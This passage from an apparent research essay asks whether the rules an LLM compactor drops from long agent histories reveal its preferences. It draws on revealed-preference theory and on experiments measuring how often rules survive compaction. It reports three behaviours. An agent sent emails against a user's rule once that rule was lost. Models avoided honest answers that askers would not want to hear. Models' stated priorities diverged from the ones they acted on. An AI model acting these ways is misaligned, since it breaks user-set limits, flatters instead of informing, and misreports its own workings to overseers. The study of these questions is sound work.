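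Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring an agent's aims requires "normative assumptions" about which aims are plausible or what counts as roughly rational, and that observation can't supply them. People can guess each other's aims because they share such assumptions. Rate-distortion theory also relies on one, that the memory uses its capacity as well as possible. Related theories explain apparent irrationality as a good use of limited computation, but Armstrong and Mindermann consider them extremely difficult to apply in practice.

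The result is less of a problem for an auditor than it sounds, because it assumes the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation and has nothing left to predict. An auditor may have seen a few hundred summaries and want to predict the next one. Explanations that fit those summaries equally well can still lead to different predictions for cases where the history is shorter or the rule matters more, so further tests can rule some of them out. If the agent is a language model, the auditor may also be able to use training records and internal activity, though someone still has to judge which of these amount to an aim.

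### Beliefs and revealed preferences

Economists and philosophers have long argued about whether choices reveal preferences. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson tried to rebuild the theory of consumer demand from choices alone, without relying on unobservable preferences. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) distinguishes this program from the stronger view that preferences in economics are just patterns in choices. If we applied the stronger view to compactors, a loss function that summarized a compactor's choices would be its preferences by definition.

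Beck sets out two standard objections. In an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. Anyone who inferred that Sam likes wasabi would make bad predictions about Sam, because the choice depended on a false belief. A compactor's omissions are ambiguous in the same way, since it may drop a rule only because it predicts that the rule will never matter.

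The other objection is that if my preference for the vegetarian dish is nothing more than my choosing it, the preference can't explain the choice. Similarly, "the compactor dropped the rule because its loss function gives rules little weight" explains nothing if the loss function only describes what the compactor drops. To be an explanation, the weight would have to correspond to something in the model that causes the compactor to drop the rule. In the vision networks discussed earlier, the inferred loss for confusing two categories was almost uncorrelated with how differently the network represented them.

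Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, answers the objection about belief by including the agent's beliefs in the description of the options. On this approach, Sam chose "what seemed to be avocado cream", and the compactor chose to leave out "a rule that will probably never come up". Preference can still be defined as a pattern of behavior, but an auditor would need to know the compactor's forecast, as well as its summaries, to describe its choices.

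Others hold that preferences are more than behavior. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that preferences, like electrons, are real even though nobody observes them directly. Guala, another philosopher of economics, treats preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have different causes in different agents. Beck points out that functionalism, which defines a mental state by its causal role, likewise applies whatever the agent is made of. Guala's view and functionalism suit language models best, because a model could have preferences in either sense whether or not it is conscious. But both views require an auditor to separate the model's preferences from its beliefs.

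*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates the probabilities a model assigns from the costs it places on errors in medical diagnosis. If missing a disease is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to diagnose the disease whenever its probability is above 1/11, or about 9%. The costs can therefore be inferred from a model's probabilities and its diagnoses together. The researchers asked models for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, and the decision could be ill, not ill, or defer. In the formula they fitted, the chance of each decision falls exponentially with its expected loss, as in the optimal channel.

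They also asked each model what costs it would use. The table gives the percentage of decisions that match the best choice under each set of costs, given the model's own probabilities.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24 | 82 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58 | 75 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41 | 73 |

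The inferred costs had an advantage because Yamin and colleagues fitted them to the same decisions, and a model that nearly always defers is easy to match. More convincingly, the inferred costs helped predict how much a model's decisions would improve when the prompt specified different costs (a correlation of 0.56). Newer models may report their costs better than these do.

The separation was incomplete, though. When the prompt stated a probability, even one the model had given earlier, the model deferred less, as if the loss from deferring had increased. Asking a compactor, just before it writes a summary, how likely a rule is to matter might also change what it keeps.

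### Inability and indifference

A compactor may also drop a rule it weights heavily because it failed to pick the rule out of a hundred thousand tokens. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against treating such a failure as a preference of the agent.

Wang and colleagues added an explicit request to preserve constraints to Anthropic's default prompt, which helps distinguish omissions caused by inability from those caused by indifference. In long chats, the request recovered about a third of the constraints that Qwen3-30B had been losing and about a quarter of those that gpt-oss-120b had been losing. These recovered constraints are the ones most likely to have been omitted out of indifference, or because the compactor misunderstood what the summary was for. However, most of the losses remained even with the clear instruction.

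The constraints could be found, since the small extractor that read one user message at a time kept most of them in the same chats. The difficulty seems to come mainly from doing everything at once in a very long text.

A model may fail to follow an instruction fully because it is unable to or because it is indifferent. These causes are hard to separate completely, because training that never penalizes a lost rule gives a model no reason to keep rules and no practice in finding them. An auditor can still give more weight to omissions in easy conditions. If a compactor omits a plainly worded rule from a short history after being explicitly asked to keep it, inability is a poor explanation.

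Some omissions are also harmless because the agent can fetch the item again, as with a file still on disk. As noted earlier, this is a poor reason to omit rules. Anthropic's prompt also includes a warning that the raw history may no longer be accessible.

### Forgetting a rule and not caring about it

The claim that a compactor's weights influence the agent's behavior is well supported. In a further test by Wang and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b had tools for tasks such as sending email and could respond freely. One rule was to draft messages but leave sending them to the user. The table gives the percentage of responses that followed the rules, excluding those too unclear to judge.

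| What the agent had to work from | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Full history without the rule | 27.8 |
| Full history with the rule | 73.4 |
| Summary of the history with the rule | 31.8 |
| Summary with the rule added after it | 99.7 |

After compaction, the agent behaved almost as if the user had never given the rule, but it nearly always complied when the rule was in plain view. Compaction changed the agent's behavior by changing what it knew, much as learning that the cream was wasabi would make Sam put down the spoon. By contrast, a person who doesn't care whether their emails go out unchecked will keep sending them after a reminder.

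A defender of the argument could shift the claim from the agent to the whole system, including the compactor and the scaffold. Even if a reminder works, the system may lose the rule again at the next compaction. Over a long session, it acts much as if the rule had little weight, and the user's messages get sent either way. So the system may well give the rule little value in the functional sense. Users would benefit from knowing this, but a developer could change it by attaching a list of rules to each summary, without altering the agent's model.

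Even at the level of the system, forgetting the rule differs from wanting to break it. An agent that wanted to send unchecked emails would look for a way around an obstacle, such as a missing permission, while an agent that had forgotten the rule would have no reason to go out of its way to break it.

### Whose weights they are

When a cheap model writes summaries for a more capable one, the inferred loss function describes the cheap model, even though the other model acts on the summaries. Self-summarization avoids this problem, but a model may still drop the rules it was working under. The research histories that Wang and colleagues used came from gpt-oss-120b itself, yet with Anthropic's prompt it kept only 8.4% of the constraints planted in them. Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3-30B kept even fewer, but the three models also differ in ability, so the comparison can't show whether familiarity with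 its own work helped gpt-oss.

The prompt also affects how much weight a compactor gives to different information. On tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b kept about twice as many constraints with Pi's prompt as with Anthropic's. Because the model was the same, the difference reflects the priorities of whoever wrote the prompts. Training affects the weights too, and as the previous section explained, it can teach a compactor to lose rules without any developer wanting that.

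An agent can adopt loss function weights that come from outside. An accountant adopts a client's priorities for a job, and people acquire most of their values from others. A reasonable test of adoption is whether the weights stay stable across contexts. If a compactor gives rules and file names the same relative weight across many prompts, users and scaffolds, that weighting is better attributed to the model than to any of those.

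Models seem to have some stable dispositions that nobody intended. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start the chosen one, so that the choice had a consequence. The researchers define a preference as a disposition to choose, whether or not models feel anything. The models tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as alphabetizing, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. They also avoided questions when the asker would not want to hear the honest answer. The researchers argue that training objectives don't easily explain several of these preferences, since training often rewards models for tedious work.

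One of their results also shows that a stable disposition may mean little. The models nearly always preferred questions that the researchers wrote to elicit the kind of text models produce when free to write anything. The researchers compare this to a preference for leisure, but the models may have just picked the option that led to their most likely output. A compactor could favor familiar kinds of content for the same reason.

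An inferred loss function describes only an agent's dispositions, which isn't enough to show that the agent endorses an aim. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider both internal representations and dispositions to act in assessing whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. One could also ask a model directly which information matters most and compare its answer with its summaries. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* did this and found an average correlation of only 0.33, ranging from 0.12 for OLMo to 0.56 for GPT-4o mini. Statistical results from clinical trials had a priority of 2.5 on a five-point scale in the summaries, but a language model rated them 4 when asked directly, and physicians rated them 5. Either the models didn't endorse the priorities they acted on or they couldn't report them accurately.

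The priorities in the summaries didn't match the readers' either. The average correlation between what the summaries kept and what human experts rated as important was 0.24, hardly better than the 0.22 for randomly chosen sentences. But the experts didn't agree closely among themselves. Stronger models' importance ratings also matched their own summaries better, so current models may do better on that comparison.

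### A test that varies the stakes

To find out whether a compactor gives weight to consequences, an experimenter could change only the stakes of a rule. Suppose an agent is freeing disk space, and the user says "Ask me before you delete anything in the scans folder". Earlier in the history, a file listing describes the folder as either "only copy" or "spare copy". The rule's wording and position are the same in both versions, but breaking it would do far more harm in the "only copy" version. The experimenter compacts each version many times and counts how often the rule survives.

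An agent is more likely to consider deleting a spare copy, so the probability that it will need the rule may differ between the two versions. To keep that probability similar, the plan for the remaining work should name the folder for review in both. The experimenter should also ask the compactor, in a separate conversation, how likely the agent is to need the rule. If the answers differ between the versions, the stakes have also changed the compactor's estimate of that probability.

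The same setup can test the other explanations by changing one thing at a time.

| What the experimenter changes | What a difference in retention would suggest |
|---|---|
| Harm from breaking the rule | The compactor gives weight to consequences |
| Chance that the folder comes up | It forecasts what the agent will need |
| Length of the history | It has trouble finding the rule |
| Whether the agent can search the old history | It allows for recovery |
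| Prompt | Some of the priorities are the developer's |
| Compactor model | Models differ in priorities or ability |

The experimenter could also vary who is harmed. In one version, deleting the folder would make the agent fail its task, and in another the task would succeed but the user would lose family photographs. A compactor that kept the rule only in the first version would give weight to the task but not to the user's other interests.

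Rate-distortion theory predicts how large the effect should be for an ideal compactor. If an agent that has lost the rule guesses and is wrong half the time, the error-rate formula from the four-facts example becomes

retention = (1 − exp(−βw)) / (1 + exp(−βw))

where w is the weight of the rule and β stays about the same because the rule is a small part of the summary. When retention is low, it is roughly proportional to the weight, so doubling the stakes should nearly double it. A tenfold increase in stakes should raise retention from 9% to about 72%. Real compactors aren't ideal, but an effect of a few percentage points would suggest that stakes carry little weight. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% reliably would take about 300 compactions of each version.

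A clear effect of stakes on what a compactor retains would be easier to interpret than no effect. In the human experiment mentioned earlier, monetary rewards didn't improve people's visual memory. This doesn't show that they didn't value money, because they may have been unable to improve their memory in response to rewards. Similarly, a compactor whose retention doesn't respond to stakes may be unable to adjust what it keeps.

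### What stated importance does

In the closest existing experiment, Wang and colleagues labeled some rules in tool-use histories as important. With Anthropic's prompt, the label raised gpt-oss-120b's retention of the rules from 9% to 22%. By the formula above, we would expect this rise if the label multiplied a rule's weight by about 2.5. With Pi's prompt, retention rose from 24% to 38%, which corresponds to a factor of 1.6. Qwen3-30B's retention rose from 0.9% to 2.0% with Anthropic's prompt.

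So users can shift the weights somewhat by saying what matters. But the label also made the rule longer and perhaps easier to notice, and it didn't explain why breaking the rule would be bad. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the compactor gives weight to consequences or responds to the word "important".

The compactors also tended to keep preferences, such as using metric units, more often than most other kinds of rule. They were worst at keeping rules about process, such as searching the web before answering, and in several settings they did no better with limits on actions, such as not sending messages. A compactor that gave weight to harm should have favored the limits on actions, because a sent message can't be taken back. This evidence is only suggestive, since there were just three rules of each kind. A preference for metric units may also come up in many more answers than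 a ban on sending messages, so the compactors may have kept the rules that the agent seemed likely to need most often.
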